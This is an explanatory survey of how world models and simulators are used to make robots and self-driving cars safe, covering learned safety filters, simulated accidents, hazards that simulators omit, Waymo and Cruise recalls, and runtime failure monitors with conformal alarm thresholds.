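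The instructions to the contractors suggest why. Contractors had to give the lowest possible rating as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, without waiting for it to fall, even if an apple was nearby. The reward model could then learn to give low rewards to views of a nearby edge, and the planner would reject plans that led there. The world model had to predict only the approach to the edge, which safe recordings also show. Its prediction of what happened past the edge hardly mattered, because the ratings came from people who already knew that cliffs are dangerous.

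This works only if there are visible signs of danger before an accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and by then it is too late to save it. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes. An agent might also avoid accidents by staying close to behavior that people rated highly, but that would not be enough in the blocks task, where the blocks are between the agent and the apples.

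Sometimes the agent's camera does not capture the warning signs of danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a simulated vehicle that overheats in a hot region. An infrared camera shows the heat directly, but an ordinary camera shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves that region. An agent trained on ordinary images could learn to avoid the sight of damage by staying in the hot region, where it would keep overheating. The method also cannot help with a danger that no person would recognize in the clip.

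### Crashing on purpose

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) introduces DROPJ, a method in which a person causes the imagined accidents. For a car-racing game, a person drove inside the world model for five minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing to compose one 50-step clip of the game, or about four hours to compose the clips for its best reward model.

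The person then spent about an hour comparing 500 pairs of clips from these drives. For each pair, they said whether each clip was safe, and chose the one they preferred only if both were. The reward model predicts their choice with the same formula as in *RENEW*, but uses each clip's total reward instead of the logarithm of its probability.

Training moves the predicted probability of choosing the first clip toward 0.75 if that clip was merely better, and toward 1 if the second was unsafe. A gap of about 1.1 points between the clips' total rewards gives a probability of 0.75, but no finite gap gives 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the rewards for safe and unsafe driving.

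The resulting car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than the two cars trained on preferences alone, but it scored lower than the better of them. Wrong answers about safety did much more damage than wrong answers about driving style. The car stayed fairly safe when researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but its training broke down once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

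When a person drives off the road in the world model, the model has to predict what happens there. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore ask for recordings of past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers. For catastrophes like a car going over a cliff, they return to the earlier solution and treat being close to the cliff as unsafe.

### Training safety limits in imagination

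A world model can also learn to predict a safety cost, so that an agent can practice keeping that cost within a limit. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added this prediction to Dreamer. One version of the agent trains its policy on 15-step imagined rollouts and raises the penalty when the predicted cost is too high. Another version plans as it acts. It discards plans predicted to exceed the cost limit and chooses among the rest by reward. If too few plans qualify, it looks for the lowest cost instead.

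On five camera-based navigation tasks, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method, with 94.3% less safety cost and a final cost close to zero. But the agent trained by acting in the test environment for two million steps and learned partly from the costs it incurred there, which would have been real collisions for a physical robot.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared several methods on similar tasks without camera images. It found that SafeDreamer had very few violations but gave up a lot of reward, and learned nothing on two tasks with legged robots. SafeDreamer could not start on one of those two tasks because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the robot's episodes could end sooner.

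Another use of a world model is to train a *safety filter*, which overrides a policy or a human operator when an action would make failure unavoidable. In its simplest form, the filter learns a value V for each latent state z:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a)) }

Here f is the world model, and ℓ is the safety margin, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. V is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If a robot has tipped an open bag so far that the contents will slide out whatever it does, V is negative even though nothing has spilled yet. The filter has to intervene before V becomes negative.

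*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a filter on a real robot arm handling a bag of Skittles, where the robot could not directly observe the candies' positions. The same filter was used with a human operator and two learned policies. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image of it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a vision-language model instead of a person to judge which of two images is safer.

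A filter cannot react to a hazard that the encoder has left out of the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested this with a ball in a maze, where a block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed. When the filter used the planner's latent state, almost every safe action looked the same to it as some dangerous one. A separate latent state for safety kept information about the block, and the filter then refused about half as many safe actions.

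*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model that generates video to train a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and plain-language instructions. For each set of four simulated tasks, it uses 750 recordings with collisions and 750 without. One network learns to judge success from the generated images, and another learns to predict the probability of a collision at each of the next eight steps. The policy is trained to keep the average predicted probability over the 16 riskiest steps below 0.2.

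In simulation, *SafeDojo*'s policy completed 53.25% of its attempts without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, the best earlier method. The gain came from completing more tasks, since about 17% of completed attempts included a collision under both methods. That share was 26% for a world-model method without a safety limit. When obstacles stood in new places, *SafeDojo* and SafeVLA performed almost equally well.

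On real robots, the policy completed 70% of attempts safely across five tasks, though there were few trials. The developers had recorded only safe demonstrations, 50 per task. Training without real collisions avoids damage, but the network treats a light touch and a hard blow alike because its labels show only whether contact occurred.

### Probing robot policies in generated video

Developers can also use imagined accidents to test a trained policy. Google DeepMind did this with its video generator Veo 2 in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team trained Veo further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would see, given an image of a scene and a planned sequence of arm positions. The policy chose its next movements from the generated images, as it would from real ones.

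The team first checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks with a two-armed robot. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

The team then edited the images to add a colored cloth, a small or large toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, and reproduced these changes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most and extra toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Veo scored 0.06 on a measure of how badly a model misranks the conditions, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1.

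For the safety tests, the team generated scenes in which a reasonable request could lead to harm. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The team repeated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These tests found dangerous behavior before anyone got hurt, and the developers could then look for it in careful real trials. But the study gives only examples and doesn't measure how often Veo misses dangers, so a policy that passes could still be unsafe. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and Veo sometimes made an object appear from nowhere.

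Video models' bias toward success is especially harmful in a safety test because it hides the failures that the test should find. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean lift. In *DreamTrue* (2026), training on altered actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points on simulated two-armed tasks.

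*StressDream* (2026) instead steers the video model toward bad outcomes of the same actions, much as ReQueST searched for the lowest predicted reward. It also predicts failure for some recorded attempts that succeeded, but these may not be false alarms, because an attempt can succeed by luck. In further training, developers can prioritize the attempts that still succeed in the pessimistic videos.

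## Hazards that the simulator leaves out

Tests in generated video can find only accidents that the video model can produce. A policy can practice indefinitely without encountering a hazard that nobody wrote into the simulator or that the world model never learned from recordings. When a policy exploits a model's error, people may notice an implausible score or absurd behavior. An omitted hazard produces no such signs, because everything in the simulation looks normal.

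### One death in 10,000 steps

Suppose a delivery robot walks over metal covers in the pavement. Each step has a 0.0001 probability of making a cover give way, which drops the robot down a shaft and destroys it. The simulator matches the street except that its covers always hold, so its prediction for each step is right 99.99% of the time. The real robot survives n steps with probability 0.9999^n.

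| Steps | Probability that the robot has fallen |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

At ten steps per second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. The model's error δ is only 0.0001, but in the earlier example an error of that size gave a safe horizon of 101 steps.

More practice does not help if the simulator leaves out the falls. A billion simulated steps should include about 100,000 falls, but this simulator produces none, however long it runs. Suppose one real street has sound covers and another has loose ones. The simulator produces the same experience for both, so training produces the same policy for both, and no analysis of the simulated data can reveal which street the robot will walk on. Unlike the robot in front of two doors, which knew that there was a pit, this robot does not know that the hazard exists.

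A learned world model can also leave out hazards that are missing from its training data. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 recorded steps contain no fall. If robots that fall can't return, and the developers use only recordings from robots that did, the data will contain no falls at all.

### Models that share a mistake

Ensemble disagreement cannot detect an error that all the models make. Write the prediction of model i as

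f_i(s, a) = f(s, a) + b(s, a) + e_i(s, a)

where f is the real outcome, b is the error that all the models share, and e_i is the error of model i alone. The difference between two models is then

f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a) = e_i(s, a) − e_j(s, a)

The shared error b cancels out, however large it is. If five simulators all assign zero probability to the covers collapsing, their disagreement about a collapse is zero, so pessimism based on disagreement adds no caution.

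Adding the hazard to one of the five simulators might not be enough. If that simulator gave the collapse its true probability, its prediction would differ from the others' by only 0.0001, which is probably too small to affect training. Developers would have to raise the probability in that simulator, or the penalty for falling, for the policy to avoid covers.

Disagreement between models can still give some protection by accident. If the recordings contain few metal covers, the models may disagree about covers simply because they are unfamiliar, and a robot with a pessimistic policy will walk around them. But if the robot has safely crossed thousands of covers, its models will all predict firm ground with high confidence. Simulators built by separate teams from separate data are less likely to share an omission, though teams with the same training and the same kind of recordings may well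 overlook the same things.

### What a failure-free record proves

Testers often have to draw conclusions from a series of trials without a single failure. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. If it were higher, a failure-free series would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. For example, 300 successful trials support a limit of 1%.

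The rule applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place. If the delivery robot completes a million simulated trips of 10,000 steps without failing, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below 3 in a million trips. On the real street, it still falls on 63% of trips. The two rates are related by

p_real ≤ p_sim + d

where d is the largest difference between the simulator and reality in the probability of any outcome of a trip. In this example, d is 0.63. More simulated trips lower only the estimate of p_sim, and measuring d takes data from the real street. To show that the real robot falls at most once in 10,000 steps, testers would need about 30,000 real steps without a fall. A robot with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them.

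Traffic in the United States causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. In October 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles per week. At that pace, 250 million miles would take more than two years. Developers update the software far more often than that, so the miles would not all test the same system.

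### Where omissions come from

Developers can look for missing hazards in records of accidents and near misses involving similar machines. They can also ask experts to work out how the system could cause harm, or inject faults, as in hardware-in-the-loop testing. Each method is better at finding some kinds of missing hazards than others.

| What the simulator leaves out | Incident records | Expert hazard analysis | Fault injection |
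|---|---|---|---|
| Physical effects | Useful once a similar machine has failed | Useful if an expert knows the effect | Useful mainly on real hardware |
| Other people's reactions | Useful if people already live with similar machines | Partly useful | Partly useful, with actors in staged tests |
| Wear and faults | Useful | Useful | Most useful |
| Rare events | Useful if they cover enough places and years | Useful for events that experts can name | Useful only after somebody has named the event |
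| Effects of the agent's own deployment | Of little use at first | Partly useful | Useful for overload and lost connections |

The physical effects missing from a simulator can be very hard to predict. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and tested the candidates on real hardware. One circuit worked by picking up radio waves from nearby computers. An ordinary circuit simulator would have left out those waves because nobody would have thought them relevant, and a simulator can leave out a dangerous effect for the same reason.

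Experts can use hazard analysis to search systematically for hazards that a simulator leaves out. In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant part by part and considers what would happen with no flow, too much flow or reversed flow. In STPA, a newer method, the team examines each command that a controller can give. It considers whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give the command, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for the wrong length of time. For a robotaxi's command to start moving again, the team might think of a car that sets off too early beside a school bus. Both methods depend on the team's knowledge, but the team can use them to identify a hazard before it causes an accident.

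Fault injection works well for worn brakes, frozen sensors and lost messages, because engineers can list the parts and make each one fail. But the simulator also computes the consequences of each fault. If it has no model of a tire coming apart, the car may only steer a little worse when the tire's pressure is set to zero.

Deploying an agent can create conditions that are absent from all earlier data. Pedestrians may step into the road more readily once they learn that robotaxis always brake. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but some first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A simulation with one car and an attentive human helper would not have shown this problem.

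### Rare events on demand

Waymo (2026) reported in February that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in virtual worlds. Its world model can generate events that the fleet has never recorded, because it is based on Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a cul-de-sac under floodwater with furniture floating in it.

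Engineers can describe a scene in words or rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also replay a recorded drive with different steering and speed to see what might have happened. NVIDIA's similar model, OmniDreams, can show a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car went straight.

These models address one kind of omission, rare events that are missing from a company's own recordings but that other people have filmed. Engineers still have to think of an event before they can request it, and the model has to get the consequences right. A convincing picture of floodwater does not establish how deep the water is or when the car would lose its grip, and two earlier driving models usually failed to show a crash that was half a second away.

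### Known hazards that cars handled badly

On April 20, 2026, about two months after Waymo presented the flooded cul-de-sac, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it restricted when and where they could drive, and it was still developing a permanent fix in May.

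The car had recognized the flooding but responded badly, so this was not a simple omission. The defect affected faster roads, and Waymo's filing does not cover what the company had simulated. The simulations may have included floods but not at that speed.

Waymo's school bus recall is a clearer case. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car off.

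Waymo's engineers knew about school buses. The danger came from combining an old feature, which existed partly to handle those buses, with a new prediction method. A simulated test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the problem, much as Starliner's test ended too early to show the clock error. Waymo found the first known case, from September 22, by monitoring cars on the road. Police and other authorities issued 12 citations over the behavior, but there were no collisions.

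Waymo validated a correction and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB is separately investigating the incidents in Austin, Texas.

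Construction zones caused a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Missing or unrepresentative training examples might explain the recognition failures, but giving the wrong priority is a bad decision about a known hazard.

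The seven cars ran the same software on the same day in the same area, so they should not count as seven independent failures. Likewise, seven cars that safely pass the same closure are much weaker evidence than seven cars that safely pass different closures, and the rule of three would overstate the evidence.

Waymo updated the software in June, but its cars had another 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned the cars from its freeways starting November 11, citing repeated entries into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states too. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no permanent fix yet.

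An accident in October 2023 looks more like a true omission. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responds. Only the company's test records could confirm that it had never simulated such a case.

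Simulation may still have made the cars much safer. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But the recalls suggest that including a hazard in the simulator is not enough. Engineers also have to vary the speed, continue the test after the car first responds correctly, and repeat it whenever the software changes.

### Objections to training in a sandbox

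Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, gives three objections to making an agent safe by training it in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a simulator. The first is that no simulation models every relevant feature of the real world, so some risk of an extremely harmful action remains however long the agent trains. The best reply is that every form of preparation leaves some risk, including the training of human pilots and surgeons, so a developer has to compare the remaining risk with that of the alternatives. But if a system could kill many people, even the least risky option may not be safe enough.

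Barrington's second objection is that agents should keep learning after deployment. They then have to try actions that may not be the best, and some of those could be catastrophic. The third objection is that developers have less control over what an agent learns from in the real world. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned racist language from its users.

Developers can answer both objections by keeping the deployed policy fixed. They can collect its recordings, remove harmful examples, update the simulator and let the next version of the policy explore there. This slows learning, and it doesn't help with hazards that are also missing from the recordings.

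Barrington proposes adding absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much good they would do. An agent under such a constraint first compares actions by their expected violation of duties, roughly the probability of a violation times its severity. It rounds these numbers and then uses ordinary value to break ties. The rounding lets it take small everyday risks, such as driving to a shop.

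If the agent rounds to the nearest hundredth of a death, an action with a 0.0001 chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the agent may take it. If it takes 10,000 such actions, it has a 63% chance of killing somebody. Barrington anticipates this and suggests rounding more finely as the agent accumulates risk.

A constraint on estimated risk works only for risks the agent knows about. If the simulator leaves out a fatal hazard, the agent calculates a risk of zero and the constraint has no effect. Barrington acknowledges that an agent may have to learn how likely the relevant outcomes are before developers can train it to recognize risk. A constraint on the act itself, such as never driving into standing water, doesn't need a risk estimate and could have stopped Waymo's car in April. But somebody has to think of the act in advance, so these constraints protect best against hazards that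 developers know about but can't simulate well.

### Agents that never stop exploring

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a natural standard for learning is incompatible with safety in a dangerous world. An agent meets this standard, called *strong asymptotic optimality*, if its expected reward eventually approaches the best still possible from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This requirement is modest because earlier mistakes don't count against the agent.

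The theorem applies when the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. For any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which it never again has a recognizable chance to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because capable agents in the real world normally have some way to destroy themselves.

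The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often:

1. Suppose the agent stops trying some sequence of actions after a certain number of attempts.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has experienced but gives maximal reward forever after one more attempt.
3. In that world, an agent that never makes the attempt stays well below the best possible reward. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in every environment.
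4. So an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every sequence, including any that could destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of doing so, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 attempts, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not rule it out. A simulator would not have answered his question, because a simulated fall reflects only what the programmer believed about falling.

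The best reply is that nobody has to build an agent that meets this standard. Cohen and colleagues themselves show that an agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability may reasonably stop exploring. In their example, a safe action always gives half a point. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and one point per step from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. On a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59. If it still gives nothing at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent has no reason to try again.

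Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. It is more likely to let the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and defers to it less and less. In a simple test with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. However, developers have to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster while exploring. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger.

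An agent can also explore by itself where it is unsure about the reward but confident that no permanent harm will follow. People do this when they order an unfamiliar dish that they may dislike but do not expect to be poisonous. A robot could likewise test its grip on a floor at low speed. But its confidence that the floor will hold comes from its model, so if the model leaves out floors that collapse, the robot will be confident on those floors too.

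## Detecting that a deployed agent has left the region its simulator covers

A policy keeps choosing actions in situations that its training never covered, and its output may look normal. Developers can run a second program beside it, a *runtime monitor*, which raises an alarm when it detects signs that the training no longer applies. The alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act and false alarms are rare enough that people keep the monitor on.

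### Three questions about the competence region

A policy's *competence region* is the set of situations in which people can rely on it after it has trained in a simulator or world model. This differs from a flight simulator's validated envelope, which describes where the simulator is accurate, because a policy that learned badly can fail in a situation the simulator reproduces well. A policy can also succeed in situations the simulator never contained.

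Nobody can draw the exact boundary of the region a simulator covers, so monitors use easier tests. They check whether the observation is unfamiliar, whether the dynamics are unfamiliar (meaning that actions have different results than before), or whether the policy is about to fail.

Whether an observation is unfamiliar, whether the dynamics are unfamiliar, and whether the robot will fail are separate questions. A snowy street looks unfamiliar to a delivery robot that has never seen snow, but the robot may walk there without trouble. Thin ice can look just like wet pavement, so the observation is familiar while the dynamics are not. The robot may also misplace a foot on an ordinary staircase that was part of its training. A monitor that only detects unfamiliar images would raise an alarm in the snow but miss the dangers on the ice and the staircase.

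### Four kinds of detector

In the table, z is an encoder network's compressed version of an observation, a is the action, and ẑ is a world model's prediction of z.

| Detector | Score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature space | min ‖z − zᵢ‖ over the training examples zᵢ | Hazards that the encoder leaves out |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the predictions f₁(z, a), f₂(z, a), … | Errors that all the models share |
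| Prediction gap | ‖z − ẑ‖, once the real z is known | Anything that has not happened yet |
| Failure predictor | Estimated probability of failure | Kinds of failure absent from its training data |

The first detector measures how far the current observation is from anything in the training data. A variant fits a probability density p to the training examples and uses −log p(z) instead. Both can raise alarms over harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth.

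Density computed on a world model's predictions can also miss unfamiliar situations, because the model may predict a familiar state from an unfamiliar one. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car drove into a zone that the training data did not cover, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. In a related test, a monitor that used only the density of the predicted state recognized 56% of unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%. Ensemble disagreement recognized 95%, but it also rejected 7% of safe states, compared with 1 or 2% for the density methods.

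The measure of disagreement in that test separates ignorance from chance:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

The entropy H measures how spread out a prediction is. If every model predicts that a coin will land heads half the time, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the predictions are identical even though the outcome is random. If half the models give heads a probability of 1 and the other half give tails a probability of 1, each prediction has zero entropy but the average of the predictions has high entropy, so u is large.

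The prediction gap is the only one of the four that compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a robot moves 45 centimeters when its model predicted 30, something is wrong, even if every model in an ensemble predicted 30. But the robot has to take the step first. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses this kind of comparison and derives the alarm threshold from the model's own predictions, so nobody has to set it by hand.

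A failure predictor is a classifier trained on runs labeled as successes or failures. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such a classifier needs the driving network's internal features. They measured each monitor by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. For a network that plans a car's path, a classifier using the internal features scored 0.868. A classifier given only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve the score.

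For a second network, which maps lanes, the best novelty detector scored 0.729, a failure predictor using internal features scored 0.780, and a failure predictor using only the finished map scored 0.825. Both failure predictors beat the novelty detectors, but the test scenes came from the same datasets as the training scenes, so the results don't show how well the predictors would work in a country with different roads, where a developer would most need them.

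### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. *Conformal prediction* is a common way to choose one using only successful runs:

1. Developers record a number of successful runs that they did not use for training, say 99.
2. They note the highest score that the monitor gave at any point in each run.
3. To allow false alarms in at most 5% of runs, they set the threshold at the 95th lowest of the 99 numbers.

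If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. This bound holds for any score, even a useless one, because it depends only on ranks. It requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

A threshold set from only a few runs can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. With ten runs, a new run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the lowest rate that a threshold taken from those runs can guarantee is about 9%.

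The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, and a bound on missed failures would require examples of failures. The guarantee weakens when conditions change, because a worn gripper, a drifting sensor or a different operator can shift the scores, making the old ranks a poor guide to new runs. It is therefore least dependable outside the competence region, where the monitor is most needed.

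*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its monitor, FIPER, combines two signals. The first is the novelty of the observation. For the second, FIPER samples many actions from the policy in the same situation and measures whether they form clear groups or scatter. Going left or right around an obstacle can both be sensible, so two tight groups are a good sign, while a wide scatter suggests high uncertainty. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals exceed their thresholds over a short period.

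The team tested it on five tasks, including two on real robots: folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a target. The results below are averages over all five. Warning time is how far into a failed run the alarm came, as a fraction of the maximum run length.

| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
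| Simpler threshold without the guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The conformal thresholds were meant to keep false alarms to between 1 and 10% of runs, so 16% was above target. One likely reason is that the tests included altered objects and starting positions, while the calibration runs did not. The headline results use the simpler threshold. With that threshold, an alarm from either signal alone would have caught every failure, but it would also have flagged 95% of the successful runs.

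### A test in a data center

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on recordings of a two-armed robot that plugs in data center cables while a technician steers it remotely. A small world model, trained only on normal runs, predicts a range of possible next observations, and the monitor uses the width of that range as its score.

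The monitor detected 95.1% of failures, most of which were dropped cables, and raised false alarms in 12.1% of normal runs. These figures are averages over 32 ways of splitting the normal recordings between calibration and testing. Each test had only nine failures and seven normal runs, and the false alarm rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits.

In one failed run, the score rose sharply while the gripper was still holding the cable. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the score returned to normal. A monitor that reports only the current score would then show nothing wrong, so an alarm needs to stay on until someone has dealt with it.

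Prediction error did slightly worse than predicted uncertainty in this test, detecting 87.5% of failures. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the next observation by luck even when the situation is unfamiliar. But with only nine failures, the difference could be due to chance, and another experiment gave the opposite result.

### When a familiar situation has different consequences

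That experiment concerned safety filters, which estimate a value V that is negative once failure is unavoidable. The robot carries out the policy's action if it would lead to a state where V is above a small margin. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback policy trained along with the filter to keep V as high as possible.

Such a filter can be wrong where its world model is wrong. The filter that Seo and colleagues developed, called UNISafe, therefore treats strong ensemble disagreement as a failure in its own right. Its safety margin is

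min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ is the ordinary margin for known failures, u is the disagreement, ε is a conformal threshold and κ sets the scale. This resembles the penalties for disagreement that some methods use in training.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The unprotected policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. A filter that accounted only for recorded kinds of failure reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. The share of trials that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%.

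UNISafe still fails to detect errors that all its models share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low in the zone until the car hit an obstacle. The models had all learned the same car speed from the same recordings, so they all made the same wrong prediction.

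The prediction gap rose as soon as the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal's own filter uses that gap. It assumes that the real next state could be anywhere within a distance q of the predicted one, and judges the action by the worst state in that range:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

In the slippery zone, q grew, V̄ fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

The filter sets q with *adaptive conformal inference*, which keeps adjusting the threshold during operation. At each step, q is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the gaps so far, and α_t changes by the rule

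α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the latest gap was larger than q and 0 otherwise. In the experiments on a robot arm, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each miss therefore lowered α_t by 0.04, which made q larger, and each step without a miss raised it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss.

This rule's guarantee holds even if conditions change. With these settings, the share of misses after T steps is always within 17/T of 20%. At the real arm's 15 steps per second, the share is guaranteed to be within 10 percentage points of 20% after about 11 seconds. Even then, all the misses could come in a row, just before an accident. Cao and Bansal also cap q to keep absurd states out of the filter's calculations, and with the cap, their guarantee again requires runs that resemble the calibration runs.

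On real hardware, the arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The team replayed recorded movements with each of several filters, for 480 runs in all. When the dustpan jerked suddenly, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the older filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. Late images look normal, so they would not make the ensemble's predictions diverge.

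These results are consistent with those from the data center if the monitors detect different kinds of problems. A robot fumbling with a cable produces unusual observations, which uncertainty can detect. Late images and a slippery floor change what happens after ordinary observations, and comparing the predicted outcome with the real one detects that better.

Disagreement can also be an unreliable warning when a monitor predicts many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied 50-step imagined rollouts in the type of world model that Dreamer uses. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the predictions tended to drift back toward situations common in the training data, so disagreement fell even as the predictions moved further from what would really have happened. Sometimes these situations also had high rewards, so the model predicted too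 good an outcome. The comparison ensemble, which predicted body positions directly instead of a compressed state, did not show this drift. Its predictions became unstable, and disagreement grew with the error.

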